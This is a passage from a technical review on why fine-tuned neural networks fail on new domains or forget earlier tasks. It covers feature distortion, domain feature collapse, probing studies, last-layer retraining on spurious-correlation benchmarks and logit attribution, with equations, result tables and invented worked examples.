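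Zhou and Srikumar found that fine-tuning BERT to label parts of speech made the different functions of prepositions harder to tell apart. The compression view predicts this, because the training labels ignore those distinctions. But a classifier's accuracy at identifying the functions fell by less than five points, so most of the distinctions remained.

### Whether training on one domain erases domain information

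Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, apply the compression argument to the domain itself. If every training image is an X-ray, a classifier never needs to record that it is looking at an X-ray, since this doesn't help it choose between diagnoses. They define domain features, $x_d$, as the smallest set of features that identifies the domain, and they require these to be independent of the features that identify the class. They then suppose that training minimises

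$$\mathcal{L} = I(x;z) - \beta\, I(z;y)$$

where $x$ is the input, $z$ the representation and $y$ the label. The quantity $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. The first term penalises the representation for storing anything about the input, and the second rewards it for what it reveals about the label, with $\beta$ setting the balance between them.

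They prove that, when the training data comes from a single domain, a representation that minimises this loss and keeps everything needed for the label has $I(x_d; z) = 0$. Storing domain features would raise the first term without improving the second. The model may then assign an ordinary label to an image from a completely different domain, because nothing in its representation marks the image as foreign.

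The argument depends heavily on an idealised loss that penalises stored information, whereas ordinary training minimises prediction error. This matters a lot for a fine-tuned model, because its pretrained weights already encode the domain. When a feature never varies in the fine-tuning data, minimising prediction error creates no pressure to preserve it and little pressure to remove it. Yang and colleagues accept that complete compression may not happen in practice and extend their argument to partial loss of information.

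In one experiment, they compared DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained on varied images, before and after fine-tuning it separately on single-domain datasets such as colon tissue, satellite pictures and food. A detector flagged any image whose representation lay far from those of the training images. They report its false-positive rate at the threshold where the true-positive rate is 95%, so lower is better and random guessing would score 95%.

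| Images to detect | Frozen DINOv2 | Fine-tuned DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| From other domains | 0.9% | 25.4% |
| From the same domain but with new classes | 79.7% | 61.9% |

(These are averages over ten datasets. Yang and colleagues leave out an eleventh, of rocks, as an outlier.)

Fine-tuning made the model better at detecting unfamiliar classes within its domain and considerably worse at detecting inputs from a different domain, as the theory predicts. But the 25.4% error rate for other domains is still far from chance, so the tuned representations had kept a good deal of domain information. When the researchers instead used the tuned model's confidence in its answer as the detector, the error rate for other domains was 43.0%, which shows that the representations held domain information that the confidence did not reflect.

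Yang and colleagues say that they don't measure $I(x_d; z)$ directly. Good detection proves that a representation contains domain information, but poor detection can mean either that the information is missing or that the detector used it badly. The experiment also tests whether a model can recognise an image from another domain, not whether it can still do its task on one. A sentiment classifier trained on film reviews could work well on patients' comments even if it couldn't distinguish them from film reviews.

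Differences in training data and in the kind of signal explain much of the apparent conflict between domain feature collapse and the studies that find strong domain signals in tuned models or in late layers. Zhao and colleagues trained their review model on five product categories, and knowing that a review is about electronics helps the model predict a hidden word such as "routers". Because the domain varied in training and improved the predictions, the theorem does not imply that the model would lose domain information.

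The traces that Minder and colleagues read from narrowly tuned models are compatible with collapse for another reason. Those models added much the same vector to everything they processed. If a model adds a "cake" vector to both a recipe and a legal contract, a researcher can use the vector to identify what the model was trained on, but not which of the two texts it is processing. Adding a constant to $z$ leaves $I(x_d; z)$ unchanged. A layer can thus carry a strong trace of its training domain without encoding whether an input comes from a different domain.

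Complete collapse is harder to reconcile with the BERT results of Merchant and colleagues. Fine-tuning changed their models' representations of in-domain text much more than those of Wikipedia sentences, so something in the models still depended on the kind of text. However, their fine-tuning sets covered many subjects and so were not single-domain in the theorem's sense. The results therefore don't show how much domain information a language model would lose if it were fine-tuned on a narrower set.

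## The view that new training damages features the earlier task relied on

Fine-tuning could also harm a model without compressing anything. All of its inputs pass through the same weights, so a change that suits the new data may damage a feature that other inputs need, or leave the output head mismatched with that feature. Researchers have applied this idea to models that do their new task badly in another domain and to models that get worse at one task while learning another.

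### A new head on old features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, start from a common recipe. A developer takes a pretrained network, attaches an output head with random weights and trains everything together. To show what can go wrong, they analyse a very simple network:

$$f(x) = v^{\top}Bx$$

The matrix $B$ turns an input $x$ into features, and the vector $v$ is the head. For one training example with target $y$, let $r = v^{\top}Bx - y$ be the error. The gradients of the squared error are

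$$\frac{\partial r^2}{\partial B} = 2r\,v x^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial r^2}{\partial v} = 2r\,Bx$$

Each training step therefore changes $B$ by a multiple of $vx^{\top}$. If an input $u$ is at right angles to every training input, then $x^{\top}u = 0$ and its features $Bu$ never change. But all inputs share the same head, which adapts to the training inputs' features as they change. The model then applies this new head to the old features of $u$. Kumar and colleagues call this *feature distortion*.

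Suppose a sentiment model has one feature and only two words matter. Let $x_1$ count "gripping", which occurs in film reviews, and $x_2$ count "caring", which occurs in patients' comments. The base model's feature is $x_1 + x_2$, so $B = (1, 1)$. The correct score is twice the feature, so the ideal head is $v = 2$. A developer fine-tunes the model on film reviews that never contain "caring", starting with $v = 0$.

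Training raises the head $v$ and the weight on "gripping" together. With very small steps, their squares grow by equal amounts, and training stops when their product reaches 2, with the head at about 1.25 and the weight at about 1.60. A film review with one "gripping" now gets the correct score of 2. A patient's comment with one "caring" scores 1.25, although its feature is unchanged.

Training only the head would have given $v = 2$ and the right score for both. Training the head first and then the whole network would have given the same result, because the error would already be zero and $B$ would not change. Stopping the original training early would not have helped, because $v$ never exceeded 1.25.

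Kumar and colleagues prove a more general version of this. At every moment of training, the out-of-domain error $L_{\text{ood}}$ satisfies

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}} \;\geq\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}}\left(\frac{\cos\theta}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\; \varphi^2/\lVert w_\star\rVert)}{(1+\lVert w_\star\rVert)^2} - \epsilon\right)$$

Here $\varphi$ measures how far the starting head is from the ideal one, and $\epsilon$ measures how far the pretrained features are from ideal. The number of features is $k$, the ideal mapping from input to output is $w_\star$, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the average squared size of out-of-domain inputs along their weakest direction. The angle $\theta$ compares the directions that the features depend on with those missing from the training data. The bound guarantees harm when the features are good and the head starts out bad, but it does not guarantee any harm when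 the head starts out right, because $\varphi$ is then zero.

### Full fine-tuning against training only the head

Kumar and colleagues tested the prediction on ten shifts between image datasets, using ResNet-50 for six and CLIP's vision transformer for four. The categories stayed the same while the pictures changed. For example, one model learned to classify satellite images of North America and was tested on images of Africa and Europe, and another learned from sketches and was tested on photographs, paintings and clip art.

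| What the developers train | In-domain accuracy | Out-of-domain accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Head first, then whole network | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Head-only training did better out of domain on eight of the ten shifts. The two exceptions were test sets built as close replicas of the training data, where the theory predicts little harm. The advantage was about 18 to 24 points on three of the eight shifts and between 2.5 and 6 on the other five. The largest gap came from the model trained on sketches, where head-only training also did better in-domain (89.4% versus 84.5%). That training set had only about 20,000 images, so ordinary overfitting probably contributed.

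Two further checks matched the theory's predictions. When the researchers used the out-of-domain test data to choose the stopping point and learning rate, the accuracy of full fine-tuning rose only to 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for head-only training. Full fine-tuning was more accurate than head-only training on unfamiliar kinds of animals, 71% to 66%, when they started from a network with worse pretrained features.

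Direct measurements of the features support the mechanism less strongly. In the animal experiment, fine-tuning moved the features of in-domain images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of out-of-domain images by 0.0167, which is 89% as far. In the linear model, inputs unlike any in training keep their features exactly. The out-of-domain features presumably moved this far because polar bears look much like the black bears in the training set. The linear model's description of a new head applied to old features is therefore an idealisation, at least for these images. Merchant and colleagues found a much wider gap between in-domain and Wikipedia text in BERT, which fits the theory better, but they did not measure out-of-domain errors.

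Head-first training cut both distances by a factor of nearly 20. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, explain why it should do something similar in transformers. They approximate the effect of fine-tuning by its first-order effect around the starting weights. The change in the features $\phi$ of an input $x$ is then

$$\phi(x) - \phi_0(x) = \eta\sum_i \Theta(x, x_i)\,V_0^{\top}\delta_i$$

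where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $V_0$ is the starting head and $\delta_i$ is the gap between the correct label and the predicted probabilities for training example $x_i$. The matrix $\Theta(x, x_i)$ describes how much a training step on $x_i$ moves the features of $x$. In the linear model it is proportional to $x^{\top}x_i$, which brings back the result of Kumar and colleagues.

Training the head first makes every $\delta_i$ smaller and the head's weights larger. Doubling the weights doubles the change in the features but quadruples the effect of that change on the scores, so the model can fit the data while changing its features less. The larger weights also make the model's probabilities less accurate, but developers can correct this by rescaling the scores. Tomihari and Sato found results consistent with this analysis in experiments with a transformer on several language datasets.

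### Forgetting one task while learning another

In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) trained three types of convolutional network on five of the ten CIFAR-10 image classes and then on the other five, with a separate head for each set. Accuracy on the first set dropped sharply. CKA between the networks before and after the second task stayed high in the lower layers and fell substantially in the higher ones.

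Two interventions suggested that the forgetting came mainly from changes to the highest layers. The networks learned the second task about as well when the researchers froze the lowest layers, so learning it required little change to those layers. After training on the second task, the researchers also reset some layers to their weights from the end of the first. Resetting the highest layers restored much more first-task accuracy than resetting the same number of the lowest layers.

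They then tested a setup closer to a change of domain, in which a network might learn to recognise "aquatic mammals" from pictures of dolphins and then train on pictures of whales under the same label. CKA again fell mainly in the higher layers.

The reset result is hard to reconcile with the layer swaps of Masarczyk and colleagues and of Harun and colleagues, which restored almost nothing. The results may differ because the lower layers in the networks of Ramasesh and colleagues changed little, so the old upper layers still received roughly the input they were trained on.

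Head-first training helped here too. When the researchers trained only the new head for up to five epochs before training the rest, the networks forgot less of the first task and learned the second about as well. Some of the forgetting therefore came from features adjusting to an untrained head, a problem Kumar and colleagues also describe.

Not every second task does the same damage. To see why, Ramasesh and colleagues analysed a network whose features stay frozen after the first task while its final layer keeps learning. The change in the output for a first-task input $x$ is at most

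$$|\Delta f(x)| \leq \eta\,\lVert\Theta(x)\rVert\,\left\lVert\frac{\partial L}{\partial f}\right\rVert$$

where $\Theta(x)$ now lists the overlaps between the features of $x$ and those of each new training input, and the last factor reflects the errors on the new data. If the features don't overlap, the old outputs can't change. If the inputs and labels are nearly the same as before, the outputs have no reason to get worse. The most damage should come from tasks of intermediate similarity, and that is what they found when they gradually blended one task's images and labels into another's.

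In one test a network learned six categories, and the researchers then changed which species made up two of them, small and medium mammals. Performance fell more on large carnivores than on the other three unchanged categories, which were vehicles, food containers and electrical devices. By the same reasoning, film reviews might be a riskier training set for a model that reads patients' comments than for one that reads legal contracts, because reviews and comments share words such as "unpredictable" but need opposite answers.

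### How much of the first task a probe recovers

A fall in accuracy, like a fall in CKA, doesn't prove that a network has lost information. In *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022) give the example that shuffling the order of the features that feed an old head makes the head's accuracy collapse, although every feature is still there.

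They therefore repeated the two-task CIFAR-10 experiment with linear probes. At each block of layers, they trained a new classifier for the first task before and after the network learned the second. The table shows the results for four of the six blocks of their ResNet, next to the CKA values that Ramasesh and colleagues reported.

| Block, from input to output | CKA | Probe before second task | Probe after second task |
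|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 63.5% | 64.6% |
| 3 | 0.78 | 77.6% | 76.5% |
| 4 | 0.31 | 80.1% | 79.0% |
| 5 | 0.22 | 85.8% | 80.1% |

The network's accuracy on the first task fell by about 22 points, from roughly 86% to 64%, but the accuracy of a probe on the top block fell by only 5.7 points. About three quarters of the apparent forgetting therefore came from a mismatch between the old head and the changed features. Block 4 shows most clearly that a low CKA score can accompany little loss of accuracy, since its score was 0.31 but its probe lost only one point.

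Ramasesh and colleagues reported similar evidence in an appendix. They trained a linear classifier on activations from throughout a ResNet that had forgotten the first task. The classifier scored 75.9%, compared with 59.2% for the network's old head and 77.1% before forgetting. It also gave more weight to the earlier layers than a classifier trained before forgetting did. The two groups' data agree quite well. Both show that most of the change is in the top layers and that a new classifier can recover most of the performance.

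A new probe can recover most of the accuracy lost on an earlier task, but not all of it, and the gap grows with further training. When Davari, Asadi and colleagues trained a network on ten tasks in a row, its accuracy on the first task fell from 82.2% to 20.8%. A new probe reached 64.8%, about 17 points below the original accuracy. In a network four times as wide, the gap was about 13 points. Training a probe also requires labelled examples of the old task, so anyone who keeps using the model with its old head is left with the 20.8% accuracy.

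### Losses that a new head does not repair

Larger pretrained models lose usable features too. In *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder on ten datasets, one at a time. They then trained new linear classifiers on the fine-tuned encoder for the other datasets and compared their accuracy with that of classifiers trained on the original encoder. Because the classifiers are new, a drop in accuracy can't come from an outdated head.

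They also tried two ways of keeping the model close to its base. One adds a penalty on the distance between the new and old weights. The other, their own proposal, penalises changes in the features:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert\Phi(x_i) - \Phi_0(x_i)\rVert^2$$

where $\Phi(x_i)$ joins together features from several depths of the model and $\Phi_0(x_i)$ is the same for the base model. The table shows the average change in accuracy on the other datasets, in percentage points.

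| Fine-tuned on | Ordinary fine-tuning | Head first | Head first, with weight penalty | Head first, with feature penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | −11.1 | −8.7 | −2.1 | −0.3 |
| Satellite images | −5.7 | −3.8 | −0.9 | +1.3 |
| ImageNet | −1.3 | −0.9 | −0.1 | +0.4 |

In these experiments, the researchers began ordinary fine-tuning with a head built from CLIP's text vectors for the category names instead of a random head. The encoder still lost up to 11 points, so a random head can't be the only cause of damage. Training on house numbers, which contain only digits, did far more harm than training on ImageNet's thousand categories. Training the head first reduced the damage in all three cases, but most of it remained.

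The feature penalty nearly removed the loss and lowered accuracy on the new task only slightly. On house numbers, accuracy was 97.0%, compared with 97.5% with head-first training alone. The penalty used only images from the fine-tuning set but also kept features stable on other datasets. Preserving only the last layer's features was not effective, which suggests that the damage isn't confined to that layer.

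Those classifiers had to learn new categories, so the experiment is better evidence about other tasks than about other domains. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Protection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, kept the categories the same. They fine-tuned CLIP on photographs, and its accuracy on sketches of the same things fell from 65.7% to 58.1%. Fine-tuning had made the features themselves less useful for sketches, because new sketch classifiers trained on versions of the model saved at intervals also became less accurate as fine-tuning progressed. This contradicts some researchers' earlier argument that the features remain good in such cases and only the head is at fault.

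They also compared ways of protecting a CLIP model during fine-tuning on ImageNet. Each method can be made stronger or weaker, and the table shows one setting for each.

| Method | ImageNet | Average of five shifted versions |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 68.3% | 58.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.5% | 53.8% |
| LoRA | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Penalty on changes in weights | 81.8% | 59.0% |
| Penalty on changes in outputs | 82.5% | 62.2% |
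| Averaging old and new weights | 80.5% | 63.5% |

The averaged model, which took 60% of each weight from the base model and 40% from the fine-tuned one, beat both on the shifted images. So fine-tuning had taught the model something useful for these images too, but the damage from ordinary fine-tuning outweighed that gain. LoRA was less reliable. When the researchers fine-tuned on photographs from the dataset with the sketches, LoRA averaged 50.2% in the other domains, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning at 50.8%.

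The success of these methods doesn't show which layers needed protecting. Averaging the weights pulls every layer back towards the base model, which could improve accuracy either by restoring damaged features in the middle of the network or by weakening late layers that were overriding good features.

### Why a small edit can spread

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, ask when fine-tuning on a few examples must change a model's outputs elsewhere. They measure *spillover* as half the average squared change in the outputs on some other set of inputs. Fine-tuning moves the weights along the gradients of the training examples. If moving the weights in those directions also affects the outputs for other inputs, those outputs have to change. With errors measured on the model's own scale, the theorem is

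$$\text{spillover} \;\geq\; c\left(\frac{\gamma\,\lVert r_0\rVert}{\sigma_{\max}}\right)^2$$

where $r_0$ is the list of initial errors on the fine-tuning examples, $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value of the matrix of their gradients, and $c$ is a constant. The overlap $\gamma$ is the smallest typical effect on the other outputs of a unit step in any direction that fine-tuning uses. Ramasesh and colleagues showed that the change is small when overlap is small, and this adds that it can't be small when overlap is large.

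The two-word model shows how this can be compatible with the account of Kumar and colleagues, in which the trouble arises with inputs *unlike* the training data. A review with "gripping" and a comment with "caring" are at right angles as inputs. But when the head is at zero, their gradients are identical, because both have a feature of 1 and only the head can change. The first step on a film review therefore changes the patient comment's score by exactly as much as the review's.

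In that example the spillover helps because it moves the patient's score from 0 towards the correct value of 2. The theorem describes change but doesn't distinguish harmful changes from helpful ones.

Awasthi and colleagues tested the theorem on small models with synthetic data, including one with a single attention layer. A penalty on weight movement made the weights move much less, but spillover was still large where overlap was large. In CLIP, however, a weight penalty clearly helped. The amount of training may explain the difference. The theorem describes small changes made to fit a few examples, where gradient descent already moves the weights close to the minimum distance needed. Full fine-tuning on tens of thousands of images may move them much further than needed, which leaves more unnecessary movement for a penalty to prevent. The bound also weakens as the number of examples grows,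 and Awasthi and colleagues did not test it on large language models.

They also argue that distance between inputs doesn't predict spillover, because spillover grew as they moved the test inputs further from the training inputs. But they did this by spreading the test inputs out more, which made them larger, and in a linear model larger inputs automatically produce larger output changes.

### Evidence from language models

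The accuracy comparisons by Kumar and colleagues, the resets and probes in the two-task experiments, and the tests of protection on CLIP all used image models. Several of those models are transformers, so differences in architecture matter less than differences in the head when applying the results to text. BERT classifiers usually get a new head, which is the case covered by Kumar and colleagues' theory. A language model that still predicts tokens after fine-tuning keeps its pretrained head, so distortion caused by a random head should be much less of a problem.

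Forgetting does occur in language transformers. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), BERT-base models that learned several tasks in sequence showed average forgetting of 19.9% under full fine-tuning and far less with LoRA. The study attributes the difference mainly to the preservation of the pretrained layers, but notes that its evidence does not fully prove this mechanism. Layer-by-layer probing gives more direct evidence. According to *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), Wu and colleagues (2021) probed BERT this way and found forgetting in its upper and middle layers.

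The published evidence for larger models is mostly CKA. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) compares four models with their pretrained versions and finds the largest changes in the later layers. *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that CKA in the middle layers fell to between 0.41 and 0.61 after training on tasks in sequence, so the change is not always limited to the later layers. Block 4 of the ResNet showed that such scores alone are weak evidence of how much a model has forgotten.

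The most detailed language experiment distinguishes the loss of a behavior from the loss of a representation. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar in which each symbol can expand into several interchangeable patterns. They then fine-tuned the models on sequences that used only half of the patterns. The other patterns' share of the output soon fell from about one half to almost zero.

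The representations lasted for orders of magnitude more training steps. The researchers replaced a permitted pattern in the input with a deleted one of the same meaning, and the two final-layer representations stayed almost identical throughout that period. The models could also still use deleted patterns in the input to predict what came next.

The two kinds of forgetting also respond differently to the learning rate $\eta$:

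$$t_{\text{behaviour}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{representation}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta^2}$$

Halving the learning rate doubles the time before the behaviour disappears and quadruples the time before the representation does. Luo and colleagues attribute the slower loss of the representation to random drift that builds up from slight noise in each update. Pulling the weights towards their pretrained values delayed or prevented this loss, while weight decay, which pulls them towards zero, made it happen sooner. They saw a similar delay in a transformer that had learned two languages and was then trained on only one.

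If this carries over to ordinary fine-tuning, a short run would mostly suppress old behaviour, and lasting damage to features would take much longer training. However, their fine-tuning data gave the models no new rules to learn, so nothing competed for the old features. A new task that needs the same features for a different purpose could damage them much sooner.

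## The view that task knowledge survives but is outweighed at the output

A model can stop producing an answer long before it stops representing it, as Luo and colleagues saw in small transformers. One explanation is that the model still computes what the old task needs, but other contributions now have more influence on the output. This is the most literal sense in which late layers could override earlier knowledge.

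### How late layers could outvote earlier ones

Since each answer's score is a sum of layer contributions, so is the right answer's lead over a wrong one:

$$s = \sum_{\ell} c_\ell \cdot (u_{\text{right}} - u_{\text{wrong}})$$

Here $c_\ell$ is what layer $\ell$ adds to the stream, counting the embedding as layer 0, and the two $u$ vectors are the output head's columns for the two answers. The model gives the right answer a higher logit than the wrong one when $s$ is positive. Each term is that layer's *direct logit attribution*. The *logit lens* shows the running total up to a given layer. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the lens as applying the final output head to an intermediate representation.

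In an invented example, a developer fine-tunes a sentiment classifier on film reviews. Its middle layers contribute +2 towards the right label on every input. Its late layers contribute +1 on film reviews and −3 on patients' comments, and the other layers contribute nothing. The totals are +3 for film reviews and −1 for patients' comments. With two labels, a total of $s$ gives the right one a probability of $1/(1+e^{-s})$, which is 95% for film reviews and 27% for patients' comments. The model gets the patients' comments wrong even though its middle layers contribute as much towards the right label as they do on film reviews.

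Accuracy alone could not show this. If the middle layers contributed −2 on patients' comments and the late layers +1, the total would also be −1, but the middle layers would be causing the error.

This example leaves out the final normalisation. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, give the usual formula:

$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma + \beta$$

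where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's entries, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned constants. Dividing by $\sigma$ scales every layer's contribution by the same amount. If $\sigma$ is 2, the +2 and −3 become +1 and −1.5, and the total becomes −0.5. The wrong label still leads, but the probability of the right one rises from 27% to 38%.

The constant $\beta$ creates a possible exception, in which a late layer changes the answer without writing anything against the correct label. Suppose all the layers together contribute +2 for the correct label, but a late layer has made the vector so large that $\sigma$ is 10. The lead shrinks to 0.2, and if $\beta$ favours the wrong label by 0.3 on every input, the model gets this one wrong.

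Normalisation also makes it harder to predict what would happen without a layer, because removing the layer changes $\sigma$. If removing the late layers lowers $\sigma$ from 2 to 1, the lead goes from −0.5 to +2, a change of 2.5, although the attribution for those layers was only −1.5. Baroni and colleagues measured this discrepancy for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, the parallel units that make up each layer's attention. It averaged 49% of the size of the true effect, and fell to zero in a version of the model that they had gradually trained to work without normalisation. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) made a similar check on a few neurons and found that the two methods differed only in magnitude. A finding that late layers contribute −3 is therefore better evidence of the direction of their effect than of its size, and researchers should confirm it by removing the contribution.

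### Retraining only the output head

The best-known evidence that relevant features can survive while a model gives wrong answers comes from image and text classifiers that rely on misleading cues. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained ResNet-50 on images and BERT on text in which a cue usually accompanied the label. They then froze the earlier layers and trained a new output head on a small dataset in which every combination of cue and label was equally common.

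| Benchmark | What the model judges | Misleading cue | Worst group, old → new head | Average, old → new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| CelebA | Hair colour | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MNLI | Relation between sentences | Negation words | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| CivilComments | Toxicity of a comment | Mentions of identity groups | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

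(The averages weight each group by its share of the training data, where following the cue usually pays.)

Since the frozen layers did not change, they must already have contained the information that the new head used. The gains were smaller for BERT than for the image models, but they were still 9 and 15 points.

A test with birds on a plain grey background supports the same conclusion without a new head. A network trained only on pictures of waterbirds over water and land birds over land had 38.4% accuracy on its worst group in ordinary test pictures. On the grey background, the same network's accuracy was 94%, about as high as that of a network trained on balanced data. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's output score for a picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The invented classifier adds scores in the same way, but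 its terms come from layers rather than parts of a picture.

Some of the surviving knowledge came from pretraining. On Waterbirds, a new head on a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet reached 88.7% worst-group accuracy, compared with 92.9% after the network was fine-tuned on the bird images. Fine-tuning therefore slightly improved the pretrained features, even though the data contained a strong misleading cue. In a network trained from scratch on the roughly 4,800 Waterbirds images, a new head reached only 53.9%.

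These results fit Uselis and Oh's finding that the last representation of Waterbirds models held nearly everything a classifier needed, and they fit the probes that recovered much of a forgotten task. But a new head can also do well with features that the network didn't learn for that task. In a control experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, then trained a new head to tell coats from dresses in the lower half of the picture. The new head scored 92.1%, while the same procedure gave 61.4% on cars and trucks, which are harder to tell apart. Researchers therefore need a baseline of this kind before they can treat recovered accuracy as evidence of surviving knowledge.

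### Why training gives a cue so much weight

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of neural networks to rely on simple features even when more complex ones predict the label equally well or better. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) studied it in two-layer networks trained on artificial data with a simple cue and a more complex feature that always determined the label. The neurons separated into two groups, one for each, and the cue's neurons persisted after the network had learned the complex feature. Retraining the output layer worked mainly by shrinking the weights on the cue's neurons.

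Let $\gamma_c$ be the relevant feature's contribution to the right answer and $\gamma_s$ the cue's. The lead is $\gamma_c + \gamma_s$ when the cue agrees with the label and $\gamma_c - \gamma_s$ when it disagrees. If they agree in a share $\lambda$ of the training data, the average loss is

$$L = -\lambda\log\phi(\gamma_c+\gamma_s) - (1-\lambda)\log\phi(\gamma_c-\gamma_s)$$

where $\phi(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. Hold $\gamma_c$ at 2. When the cue is right 90% of the time, the loss is lowest with $\gamma_s$ at about 1.3, so the model still answers correctly when the cue misleads. When the cue is right 99% of the time, the best value is about 2.9, and the lead on the misleading examples is −0.9. The relevant feature contributes the same amount in both cases. On balanced data, where $\lambda$ is 0.5, the best value for the cue is zero, which is why a balanced set works so well for retraining.

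A strong cue also slows the learning of the relevant feature. Suppose the network has learned only a cue that is right 90% of the time, and so gives the cue's label a probability of 90%. Its error is 0.1 on nine tenths of the examples and 0.9 on the rest, which averages 0.18. Without the cue, it would be guessing, with an error of 0.5. The cue therefore reduces the training signal for the relevant feature to 36% of its original strength. For a cue that is right on a fraction $\lambda$ of examples, the factor is $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$, which falls to 4% when the cue is right 99% of the time and to zero when it is always right. If the cue is strong enough, the network may not learn the relevant feature, and a new head would then be unable to use it.

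Both calculations describe cues in the fine-tuning data. They would apply to a new domain if, for example, words that reliably signal sentiment in film reviews meant something else in a hospital.

### Where a new head is not enough

The predicted limit appears when the cue is almost perfect. Kirichenko and colleagues coloured handwritten digits so that colour predicted the class with varying reliability. A network trained without this link scored 94.5% on its worst group.

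| How often colour matches the class in training | Worst group, old head | Worst group, new head |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0% | 77.3% |

Even with a perfect cue, the network kept a good deal of information about the digits' shapes. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (Du, 2023) reports a larger loss of information in an experiment that attached handwritten digits to photographs of cars, trucks, cats and dogs. In training, the digit 1 appeared only with cars and cats, and a different digit appeared with trucks and dogs. When the digits no longer matched the photographs, accuracy fell to 49.2%. A new head raised it to 68.1%, but a network trained on the photographs alone reached 87.8%.

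Even with the old head, the network distinguished vehicles from animals 96.8% of the time, but it labelled 99% of the dogs paired with the digit 1 as cats. During training, it had needed the photograph to distinguish a car from a cat, but the digit was enough to distinguish a cat from a dog. Du suggests that the intermediate layers may have lost the finer distinctions. If so, the missing 20 points fit the compression view better than the view that task knowledge survives but is outweighed.

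Features can also be too entangled for a linear head to separate. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, retrained the head of a skin-cancer classifier. In its training images, coloured patches stuck to the skin appeared only beside benign lesions. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell from 94.3% to 77.7%. Some neurons responded to the lesion when there was no patch but to the patch when there was one. A head can reweight such a neuron, but it can't keep one response and discard the other. Le and colleagues identified these neurons from activation maps of example images, so it is unclear how much of the remaining error they cause.

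After retraining, the skin model correctly classified 98.6% of malignant lesions with a patch, a much higher share than without one. No real images of this kind existed, so the researchers had made them by pasting patches onto photographs. The new head may have learned to treat pasted patches as a sign of cancer, which would mean it had partly replaced one misleading cue with another.

The data used to retrain the head matter more than the retraining itself. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, varied how common the rare groups were in both the original training data and the retraining data. Retraining gave significant gains only when the retraining data were better balanced than the original data. A new head was also about as accurate as a whole network trained from the start on equally balanced data. Retraining a head on more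 film reviews should therefore improve its accuracy on patients' comments very little. The new head needs labelled examples in which the film-specific cues don't predict the sentiment.

Hill and colleagues first suspected that retraining helps by undoing neural collapse, the compression of each class to a single point. They found no strong evidence of collapse in ResNet-50 or BERT, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. At least in these fine-tuned BERT models, the new head can't be helping by reversing collapse.

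A change of domain is also harder to fix than a misleading background. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the head of an ImageNet classifier on ordinary photographs and versions in which style transfer had removed the usual textures. Accuracy on drawings, paintings and other renditions rose from 23.8% to 27.2%, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.0% to 74.5%. One might expect a larger gain if the features for recognising drawings were intact but underweighted, although the altered photographs may have been poor training for drawings.

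### Telling a bad head from a bad late contribution

Retraining the head shows that the last representation is good enough for the task, but not whether late layers added the misleading signal. The table shows three invented models that give the same patient's comment a score of −1. In each model, the stream has one direction for the task and another for a cue, and each pair (task, cue) shows how much a group of layers adds along those directions. The new head uses only the task direction.

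| Fault | Middle layers add | Late layers add | Old head's weights | Old head | Old head without late layers | New head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The head overweights the cue | (2, −1) | (0, 0) | (1, 3) | −1 | −1 | +2 |
| Late layers add the cue | (2, 0) | (0, −3) | (1, 1) | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Late layers erase the task signal and add the cue | (2, 0) | (−2, −1) | (1, 1) | −1 | +2 | 0 |

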